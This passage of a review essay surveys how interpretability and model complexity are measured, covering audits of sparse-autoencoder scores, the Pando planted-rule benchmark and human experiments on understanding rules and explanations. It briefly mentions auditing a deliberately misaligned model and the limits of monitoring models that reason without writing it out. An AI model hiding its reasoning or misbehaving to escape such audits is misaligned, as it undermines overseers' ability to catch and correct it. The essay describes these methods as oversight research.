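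Their theory relates the average number of active features (the rate), the reconstruction error (the distortion) and the polysemanticity. In the theory, each concept is a direction in the network's activity. A feature's polysemanticity is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the feature and the nearest concept, and an SAE's polysemanticity is the average over its features. A feature that points exactly at "French" scores 0, and one halfway between "French" and "legal" scores 0.5.

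Suppose an SAE has room for only two features, but the text contains three concepts: French, law and sport. Of every 100 tokens, 10 are in French legal text, 2 in other French text, 2 in other legal text and 15 in text about sport.

| Features in the dictionary | Concepts missed per 100 tokens | Active features per 100 tokens | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal; sport | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| French legal; sport | 4 | 25 | 0.25 |
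| French; legal; sport | 0 | 39 | 0 |

With two features, the dictionary that merges French and legal is both more accurate and sparser than the one that keeps them separate. Merging helps here because French legal text is more common than legal text in other languages. With a third feature, the dictionary doesn't need to merge the concepts, but more features are then active. An SAE trained only for accuracy and sparsity can therefore learn features that mix concepts.

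In general, for SAEs that meet a given limit on error, tightening the limit on polysemanticity can only raise the lowest achievable number of active features or leave it unchanged. This is because a tighter limit can exclude SAEs but can't add any.

Mencattini and colleagues turn this into a test. They look for pairs of SAEs in which one does at least as well as the other on both sparsity and error, and better on at least one. The better SAE should have more mixed features, since that is how it would have gained its advantage. They then count how often a proxy orders such pairs the wrong way. The rate would be zero for a faithful proxy and 50% for a coin flip.

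They applied the test to published scores from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, SAEBench, for SAEs trained on Google's open language model Gemma. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active, while ReLU SAEs typically rely on a training penalty to keep the number low.

| Score | What it looks at | Pairs in the wrong order, TopK | Pairs in the wrong order, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a written label predicts when a feature activates | 88.6% | 99.3% |
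| Unlearning | Whether switching off features removes chosen knowledge | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Disentanglement | Whether one attribute can change on its own | 73.3% | 85.7% |
| SCR | Whether switching off features removes a misleading cue | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| TPP | Whether switching off a concept's features affects only that concept | 52.5% | 86.2% |
| Isolation | Whether changing one attribute leaves others alone | 52.0% | 77.8% |
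| Absorption | Whether narrow features take over cases from a general one | 48.0% | 76.6% |
| Splitting | Whether one concept breaks up into several features | 44.1% | 41.1% |
| Sparse Probing | Whether a few features suffice to detect a known concept | 35.1% | 70.9% |

On the TopK SAEs, AutoInterp and Unlearning clearly contradicted the prediction, while TPP, Isolation and Absorption were close to chance. Disentanglement and SCR fell between these two groups. Only Splitting and Sparse Probing agreed with the prediction, both weakly. Sparse Probing did best on the TopK SAEs but ordered most of the ReLU pairs wrongly.

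AutoInterp, which uses a language model as a judge, is the most expensive of the nine scores and did worst. Mencattini and colleagues don't test why. One plausible reason is that mixed features can be easy to label. "French legal text" describes the merged feature in the example exactly, so that feature would get a high score. But people might also find that feature easy to understand, so AutoInterp could be a reasonable measure of whether people can understand a feature even if it measures mixing poorly.

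The test itself also has a weakness, because the theorem is about the best achievable SAE under each limit, while the test compares SAEs that people actually trained. A badly trained SAE can have more active features, more error and more mixing than a good one, and even a perfect measure of mixing would fail the test on that pair. A larger dictionary can also improve sparsity and error without extra mixing. The audit is therefore good evidence that the nine scores are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that AutoInterp points the wrong way.

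### Pando: recovering a rule that researchers planted

A researcher who trains a model to follow a known rule doesn't need a theory of what makes a score good. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes/no decisions using known decision trees. Each input had ten named fields, such as details that affect a car's price or the level of oversight on an AI system. The trees were one to four levels deep. A tree of depth four used four of the ten fields and had 15 questions.

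All the models started from the same version of Gemma, which has about two billion parameters. Some learned only to answer, while others also learned to give a short reason, either the true rule or a false one based on entirely different fields.

Zhong and colleagues then gave a language model ten inputs, the trained model's answers to them, and one interpretability tool's output on them. The language model had to write down the rule, and a second language model used that rule to predict the answers to the remaining 90 inputs. This is forward simulation with a machine in place of the person. The accuracies below are for the models that had learned to give no reasons.

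| Evidence | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
| Examples + simple gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Examples + relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| Examples + SAE features | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples + circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 73.3% |

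Gradient methods, which estimate how much each field influences the answer, helped, as did relevance patching, a refined version of them. SAE features and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, gave no reliable benefit over the ten examples.

Results from the car-buying models suggest why. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores for individual fields, but only 0.1% for the SAE method. The SAE features were no better than chance at separating the fields that mattered from those that didn't. They can represent a car's colour well without showing whether colour affects the decision, which is what an auditor needs to know.

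The steep fall in accuracy with depth is weak evidence for tree depth as a proxy, because much of the difficulty lies in discovering the rule. Ten examples can't reach all 16 end points of a tree of depth four, but someone with the tree on paper would only need to answer four questions per decision. The number of parameters would not have been a useful proxy either, since it was essentially the same for a one-question rule and a fifteen-question rule.

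The models' own reasons are more informative about complexity measures. Examples plus true reasons gave 81.8% accuracy, the best result for those models, while examples plus false reasons gave 73.1%, below the 75.0% from examples alone. In Zhong and colleagues' illustration, the true and false reasons each contain three conditions, so a count of conditions would rate them as equally interpretable.

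Pando is a small, artificial setting, and a different reader might extract more from the same tools. To check for easy improvements, Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best variant beat relevance patching by only one to two percentage points, and the agent found no new kind of signal. Real audits are probably harder, because important features may not appear as named fields in the input.

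### Trained networks against random ones

Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem as a 2009 brain-scanning study, in which Bennett and colleagues showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

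*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automated interpretability scores were high even for random structure. A high score on its own therefore doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found anything the network learned.

The labels for a random network may still be correct. Text has structure before any network processes it, and similar words can produce similar activity even when the weights are random. A feature might respond to French words and be correctly labeled "French". It would describe the input correctly but give no information about what training did, much like the SAE features in Pando.

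A developer who reports an automated score should therefore also report the score for a random network of the same design. The gap between the two is more informative than the developer's score alone. For the same reason, tests of forward simulation subtract how well people do without an explanation. Méloux and colleagues want to go further and treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternative explanations, which are harder to beat than a random network.

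### Why compressibility is not readability

Two proxies can agree almost perfectly without either measuring interpretability. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared two measures of a trained network's complexity. One is how coarsely they could round the network's weights before its loss (its average prediction error) rose by more than 0.5. The other is the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as one tolerates less extra loss.

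If V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Take a model with two weights. If its loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If its loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value in its range, and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. The second model is simpler in this sense because nobody has to specify w₂.

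This connects to description length. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, grows roughly as λ log n for n data points. They also derive an approximate number of bits needed for each of a network's d weights:

bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

One study tested the relationship between the estimated coefficient and compressibility on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. Over a large range of training, the number of distinct values needed for the rounded weights rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fits leave out some of the saved copies, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings used to compute them. Still, this is strong evidence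 that the coefficient tracks compressibility.

The experiments didn't test readability, so their results aren't evidence about it. Both measures reflect how much the weights can change before the model gets worse. After rounding, the largest model still has 6.9 billion weights, connected in the same way, for a person to make sense of. The estimated coefficient also rose during training, so a supervisor who took a low value as a sign of interpretability would prefer copies from early in training, which had learned the least.

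Readability may also change while model size stays the same. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. Cammarata also thinks that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

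### How much a finding about a network's internals can support

Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability claims go beyond their evidence. They distinguish three levels of causal claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Suppose a chatbot refuses some harmful requests. A first-level claim is that a pattern of internal activity predicts refusal. A second-level claim is that changing the pattern changes how often the chatbot refuses. A third-level claim is that, for one harmful request the chatbot answered, a particular change would have made it refuse.

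An automated interpretability score supports only the claim that a label predicts when a feature activates. It doesn't show that the network uses the feature for anything. Different dictionaries of features can also be equally sparse and have equally low reconstruction error, so a developer who finds one of them can't conclude that its features are the ones the model uses.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The ambiguity would still matter in a lender's validation file. "This feature encodes missed payments" could mean that the feature correlates with missed payments or that loan refusals depend on the feature, and a supervisor looking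 for discrimination needs to know which.

A more pragmatic view judges interpretability tools by their usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* likewise ties progress to testable tasks on current models. On this view, if a tool helps auditors catch more misbehaviour, it matters much less whether its features are the uniquely correct ones.

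Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a task is informative only if it carries over to the situations that matter. They point to classifiers built on SAE features, which failed when the data changed. Similarly, a tool that finds planted errors in a mortgage model may miss errors in a small-business loan model. The lender can't predict when the tool will stop working without knowing why it worked.

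In practice, the pragmatic standard is easier to use, because a regulator can specify a task and check the result. The objection limits how far an approval should extend, so evidence from mortgage models should count only for mortgage models. Both sides also agree that sparsity, reconstruction error and automated scores reveal little about the structure a model has learned, which is the point most relevant to complexity measures. Joshi and colleagues credit the pragmatic approach with addressing this known failure.

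### What developers of large models now aim for

Guide Labs tries to build interpretability into its models by passing their internal activity through a layer of labelled concepts before they produce an output. For *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company labelled its training data with more than 33,000 concepts, then measured how accurately its models detect the concepts, how separate labelled and newly discovered concepts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the learned concepts match their labels. All four measures improved with more training compute. Increasing model size mainly improved detection and separation, while adding data mainly improved how well concepts matched their labels.

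This is a useful counterexample to the idea that larger models must be harder to interpret. But the training directly rewards some of the properties Guide Labs measures, so improvement with scale is less surprising than it would be in an ordinary model. The design makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an output, but a large network still determines which concepts are active, and the measures don't show how. The company reports no test of whether people understand the larger models better.

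In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not readable or faithful explanations. The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training, and AI agents that used them did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Because a fluent description can be false, the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

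Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what they write. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Regulators should therefore expect to see evidence about whether a tool detects particular kinds of misbehaviour before they see a short, complete description of a frontier model whose length they could measure.

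## Experiments on whether people understand smaller models better

Researchers can test directly whether people understand a list of twelve rules better than a longer list, but they first have to decide what counts as understanding. A loan officer who correctly predicts what the model will do with a new applicant (forward simulation) might not notice when the model is about to make a bad decision (error detection). Researchers can also ask which of two models the officer finds easier to follow (preference) or more believable (plausibility).

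Experiments since 2011 have covered simulation, error detection, preference and plausibility. Researchers can mark answers right or wrong only for the first two. Making a model smaller does not affect all four in the same way.

### Early studies of tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, yes/no trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in one sum. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, according to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and also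 voted them the easiest to use.

Fürnkranz and colleagues report in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity.

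In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students which of two models they found more understandable. Later accounts of the results conflict. Piltaver and colleagues describe 50 students who found complex models less understandable. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe 100 students who rated larger models as more understandable when the data covered labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about. The same students preferred smaller models for data on contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. This second account is more detailed and quotes Allahyari and Lavesson's explanation that extra steps and attributes may have helped students follow a decision on a familiar subject.

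That explanation fits an older result from Kononenko, who found in 1993 that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against. A doctor who knows that ten things affect a prognosis has a reason to distrust a rule that mentions two. This gives some support to Doshi-Velez and Kim's hypothesis that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model, but only as a claim about preference, because none of these experts had to predict what the model would do.

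Piltaver and colleagues measured performance as well as opinions. They asked 98 questions about small decision trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as mammals and fish, a subject all the participants knew. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists.

Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Participants were right 98% of the time when they used a tree to classify an animal, 96% when they checked a statement against the tree, and 88% when they identified which attributes would need to change for the animal to be in another class. Accuracy fell to 73% when they looked for an unusual property of a class, such as being unable to fly for a bird.

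The most important property of the trees was question depth, Piltaver and colleagues' term for how far down the tree a person has to go to answer a particular question. Developers rarely report it. In the classification task, among trees of the same size, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them harder in 16 of 18. Trees with more end points also slowed people down, but only on questions that took them beyond the top of the tree. This is good evidence for Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed to reach one prediction. A lender that wants to show that loan officers can explain individual refusals should report the length of the paths applicants follow as well as the size of the tree.

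Experience also mattered, since experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64% with the same trees and questions. A complexity limit that suits one group could easily be wrong for the other.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied a model's size separately from whether people could see its formula. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

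The researchers chose apartments for which the two models made the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the model looked, not how accurate it was.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each version of the model and another 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

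When people could see the model, its size greatly affected how well they could simulate it, meaning guess its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula did best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, below even those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but the pattern recurred in their second experiment.

Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula deviated from its predictions about as much as those who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

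The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a model's price when it was too high. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there are. One apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two models priced differently but both too high. People with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, and those who saw a formula made larger errors than those who didn't.

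The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices typical of the US as a whole, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5, because they moved half of the way to the prediction. Again there was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But this time showing people the model did not stop them from correcting the mistakes.

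Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a visible formula gives people so much to read that they overlook what is odd about the apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't see it, but this difference essentially disappeared among participants who got the message. This result fits the overload explanation and means the harm is avoidable. A lender could flag unusual applicants, or have loan officers write down their own view before they see the model's prediction.

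So a lender could pass a simulation test with a short, visible model and still have loan officers who miss its worst decisions. Such a model may still help validators, who look for weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their traps by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms, which they say would have been much harder with a hidden model. The laypeople hindered by the same formula were looking at one apartment at a time.

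### Which kind of complexity takes the most time

The apartment experiments compared only two model sizes. Two studies by a team mostly at Harvard varied the form of an explanation in smaller steps. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used if-then rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw some facts about an alien, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation fitted the rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also asked participants to predict a recommendation and to say whether the answer would change if one of the facts did.

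Both studies varied three properties:

- length, from two to ten lines, with two or five terms in each line's output;
- the number of newly defined concepts, from one to five;
- how often the same input terms recurred.

A line introducing a new concept might define an alien as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and other rules could then use "windy". The researchers also tested an unnamed version, which wrote out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it applied.

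All participants worked on Mechanical Turk, with instructions to prioritize accuracy over speed. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among participants who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan, recipes | Narayanan, medicine | Lage, recipes | Lage, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term per line | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
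| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Each new concept added more time than each new line in all four columns. Repetition added little, and its effect in the later study was too small to distinguish from chance. Narayanan and colleagues nevertheless describe added lines as increasing response time the most. Over the full range tested, this was true in their medical version, where going from two lines to ten added about 26 seconds and going from one concept to five added about 18. In their recipe version, the same changes added about 30 and 34 seconds. In the later study, new concepts clearly added more time over the full range as well, at about 24 seconds compared with 8 or 9 for new lines.

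Participants were also faster when the concepts had no names, even though the lines were then longer. The researchers had expected the opposite. Part of the reason may be that each definition adds a line and makes the reader look in two places instead of one. The concepts were also arbitrary. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster, so "debt ratio" might help a credit specialist even though "windy" did not help these participants.

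A limit on the number of rules or conditions fits these results poorly. Combining several inputs into an index lowers the count but adds the kind of complexity that took readers the most time. Repeating "missed two payments" in four of a lender's rules raises the count of conditions, though repetition hardly slowed readers. A useful count would at least have to list defined concepts separately.

Neither study found that complexity had much effect on accuracy. In Lage and colleagues' results, no change to the explanation had a statistically significant effect. In Narayanan and colleagues' results, the two clearest effects were both in the medical version, where accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. One possible reason is that harder explanations make people slow down and think.

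The way the researchers selected participants also limits what the accuracy results can show. Narayanan and colleagues analysed 452 of the 600 people they recruited, and Lage and colleagues analysed 367 of 900. They excluded nearly all of the others for failing practice questions. Many of those people were probably rushing to collect their payment, as the researchers say, but some may have been unable to follow the rules. The results show that extra lines slow down people who can already use rules like these, but they provide little evidence about a loan applicant who can't.

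People were mostly less satisfied with explanations that took them longer to use. They rated longer explanations as harder to use, and usually did the same for explanations with more new concepts. Lage and colleagues point out that workers who finish faster earn more per hour, so these ratings may partly reflect pay.

The type of question mattered at least as much as the length of the explanation. In Lage and colleagues' length experiment, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would change the answer than to predict the recommendation, which is more time than eight extra lines added. They also made more mistakes. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval is asking this harder kind of question, so a test of simple prediction would overstate how well the rules serve that applicant.

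### Why longer rules can seem more believable

A person can apply a rule perfectly without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

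They tested plausibility with pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. The rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases, but one was longer. One rule might identify an edible mushroom by its smell alone, and the other by its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spores. Paid online workers in the US, Britain and Canada said which rule was more plausible. The researchers then calculated the correlation between length and preference, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that preference for the longer rule always grew with the difference in length.

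| Subject | Judgements | Correlation with length | After checking that people understood "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Shorter rules had no advantage on any subject, while longer ones had a clear advantage for cities and mushrooms. The advantage for cities disappeared in a second experiment that screened participants on their understanding of the word "and". In ordinary speech, "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, but two conditions joined by "and" in a rule must both hold. Someone who reads "and" in the ordinary sense may think a longer rule covers more cases.

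The share of people who failed the entry quiz used for screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many people may misread the word that joins two conditions in a rule, even though such a rule is short by any measure.

For mushrooms, longer rules remained more plausible after the screening. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to an experiment in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The combination can't be more probable than either of its parts, but the added detail makes it match the description better. A rule with more conditions could be persuasive for the same reason.

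People can also overlook how much data supports a rule when they judge its plausibility. In a third experiment, participants compared pairs of rules about films and saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). Across the pairs, people favoured rules with higher percentages but gave no weight to the number of films. A developer who chose explanations by how convincing people found them could therefore end up with longer rules that rest on less data.

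### Preferences between equally good solutions

A recent experiment shows that much of a preference for simplicity may be about presentation. *Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) showed people two solutions to a packing problem and asked which was easier to understand. The task was to fit as much as possible of seven to nine items of different sizes into four to six bins, much as a hospital might divide patients with different needs among nurses. Both solutions were optimal, so participants didn't have to trade simplicity against quality.

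The researchers computed three properties of each solution:

- Distance from an obvious method. The method fills the largest bin first, always with the largest item that still fits. The measure counts how many placements one would have to add or remove to get from the solution to the method's result.
- Complexity of the bins' contents. This was meant to be low for bins that hold few items and are nearly full or nearly empty.
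- Disorder of the display. This is zero if bins and items appear in order of size. A list of items with sizes 9, 5, 7 and 2 has one of its six pairs out of order, which gives a disorder of 1 − (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.33.

For the preregistered study, the researchers recruited 87 participants online from the US and Britain and included 73 of them in the analysis. Participants tended to choose the simpler solution on all three measures. A one-standard-deviation increase in a solution's relative disorder lowered the probability of choosing it by 8.8 percentage points. The drop was 7.6 points for distance from the obvious method and 5.7 points for the bins' contents.

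Response times gave weaker support. In an earlier exploratory study, people decided faster when the two solutions differed more on any of the three measures. In the preregistered study, only distance from the obvious method had a reliable effect, about 4% per standard deviation, or 0.3 seconds on a typical 7.5-second decision. The three measures and a control for the shape of the layout together accounted for about 8% of the variation in choices. Most participants gave consistent answers, so other properties probably affected their choices too.

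The display had the strongest effect, and a developer can improve it by sorting the rows and columns without changing the solution. Sorting may help people, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because participants didn't have to do anything with the solution they chose. Someone who saw why a packing worked would have given the same answer as someone who just liked its tidy layout. Pegler and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate interpretability from superficial preference, and propose asking people to complete unfinished solutions or find errors in them.

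Correct predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than stated preferences because participants can predict incorrectly. If a loan officer says that twelve rules are easy to understand but then predicts the wrong decision for half of the applicants, the supervisor learns that the officer was mistaken, which a survey of preferences would not have shown.

### Whether the results support a numerical limit

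The experiments with the most detailed measurements all used models smaller than the lender's. The alien rules had at most ten lines, and the largest animal trees had eleven end points, equivalent to eleven rules. Most participants in the larger studies were online workers, and the remaining participants across all the experiments were mainly students and computing specialists. None of the researchers recruited bank validators, supervisors or people who had been refused a loan.

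The two alien studies also did not look closely for a point at which understanding breaks down. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat the claim that people can follow only about seven rules, but seven falls between the lengths tested, which were two, six and ten lines in one study and two, five and ten in the other. Both teams fitted linear trends to their results, which assumes that each extra line has the same effect, so the fits could not show a length at which understanding suddenly drops.

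A regulator could still derive a length limit from the time it allows for an explanation. If it allowed ten seconds more than a two-line explanation takes, the limit would be about five lines by Narayanan and colleagues' estimates and about eleven by Lage and colleagues'. Lage and colleagues' later study mixed three tasks and constructed its rules differently, which may explain the gap, but a bank's rules and tasks would differ from those in both studies much more than the studies differ from each other.

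| Outcome | Effect of size | Support for a numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Much easier with two visible features than with eight | Some, for visible linear models, but nobody tested three to seven features |
| Correcting the model's mistakes (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | No strong effect of the number of features; a visible formula hindered correction in three of four experiments | None |
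| Answering questions about a tree (Piltaver and colleagues) | Deeper questions took longer; the number of end points mattered less | Favours reporting path length, without a cut-off |
| Time needed to use rules (Narayanan and colleagues; Lage and colleagues) | About 1 to 4 seconds per line and 5 to 8 per new concept | Only with a time budget for a specific task |
| Accuracy in using rules (Narayanan and colleagues; Lage and colleagues) | Little or none, among people who passed the practice questions | None |
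| Preference between models (Allahyari and Lavesson) | Accounts conflict; may depend on knowledge of the subject | None |
| Plausibility of rules (Fürnkranz and colleagues) | No advantage for shorter rules; longer ones favoured for mushrooms | None |
| Preference between packings (Pegler and colleagues) | People preferred simpler structure and tidier displays; the size of the problem was the same within each pair | None |

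## Experiments on whether explanation scores predict understanding

Most of the people in those experiments were judging something short enough to read. A lender with a large neural network has to give its loan officers an explanation instead. This is often a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output, such as 0.4 for missed payments and 0.1 for income. The lender can compute scores for such an explanation without any loan officer using it. Several recent experiments compare these scores with what people understand or how they rate the explanations.

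### How to calculate faithfulness, stability and sparsity

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations without human participants, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Faithfulness is the most common target, with 18 groups aimed directly at it. Other groups measure stability, size, agreement with human expectations, or computing time.

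One common test of faithfulness deletes the inputs one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important. If the ranking is right, the model should quickly become unsure of its answer. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure this uncertainty by the entropy H of the model's prediction. For a case x with d inputs, let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the same case without its top k inputs. The score is

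deletion score = 1 − (1/d) × Σₖ [H(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)] / [H(x⁽ᵈ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to d. Each fraction is the share of the total rise in uncertainty that has happened after k deletions. Suppose a credit model has four inputs, and deleting them in the explanation's order produces 60%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the rise. The average is 87.5%, so the score is 0.125. In the reverse order, the shares might be 0%, 10%, 40% and 100%, for a score of 0.625. Lower is better.

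The test can fail when inputs overlap. If the model uses both "missed payments" and "months in arrears", deleting either one may barely change the output, even though both matter.

Stability measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly:

stability score = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖₂ / (|f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ)

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions, f(x) is the model's output, ε is the small change to the input, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a slightly higher income changes the output by 0.01 and moves the attributions by a distance of 0.05, the score is about 5. Lower scores mean a more stable explanation.

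For sparsity, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the sum of the attributions' sizes by the square root of the sum of their squares:

sparsity score = ‖φ‖₁ / ‖φ‖₂

The score is 1 if a single input gets all the credit, 2 if four inputs share it equally, and 4 if sixteen do. A lower score therefore means a sparser explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues list many alternatives, such as counting the inputs whose credit exceeds a cut-off or measuring the explanation's file size.

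An explanation that attributed every applicant's result entirely to missed payments would get perfect scores for stability and sparsity, regardless of what the model did. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example, and they treat faithfulness as the foundation for the other qualities. They include brevity because people can absorb only limited information, but they call it a proxy and say that only tests with people can establish actual interpretability. They also found that few scores have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

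### What happens when an explanation is 85%, 70% or 55% correct

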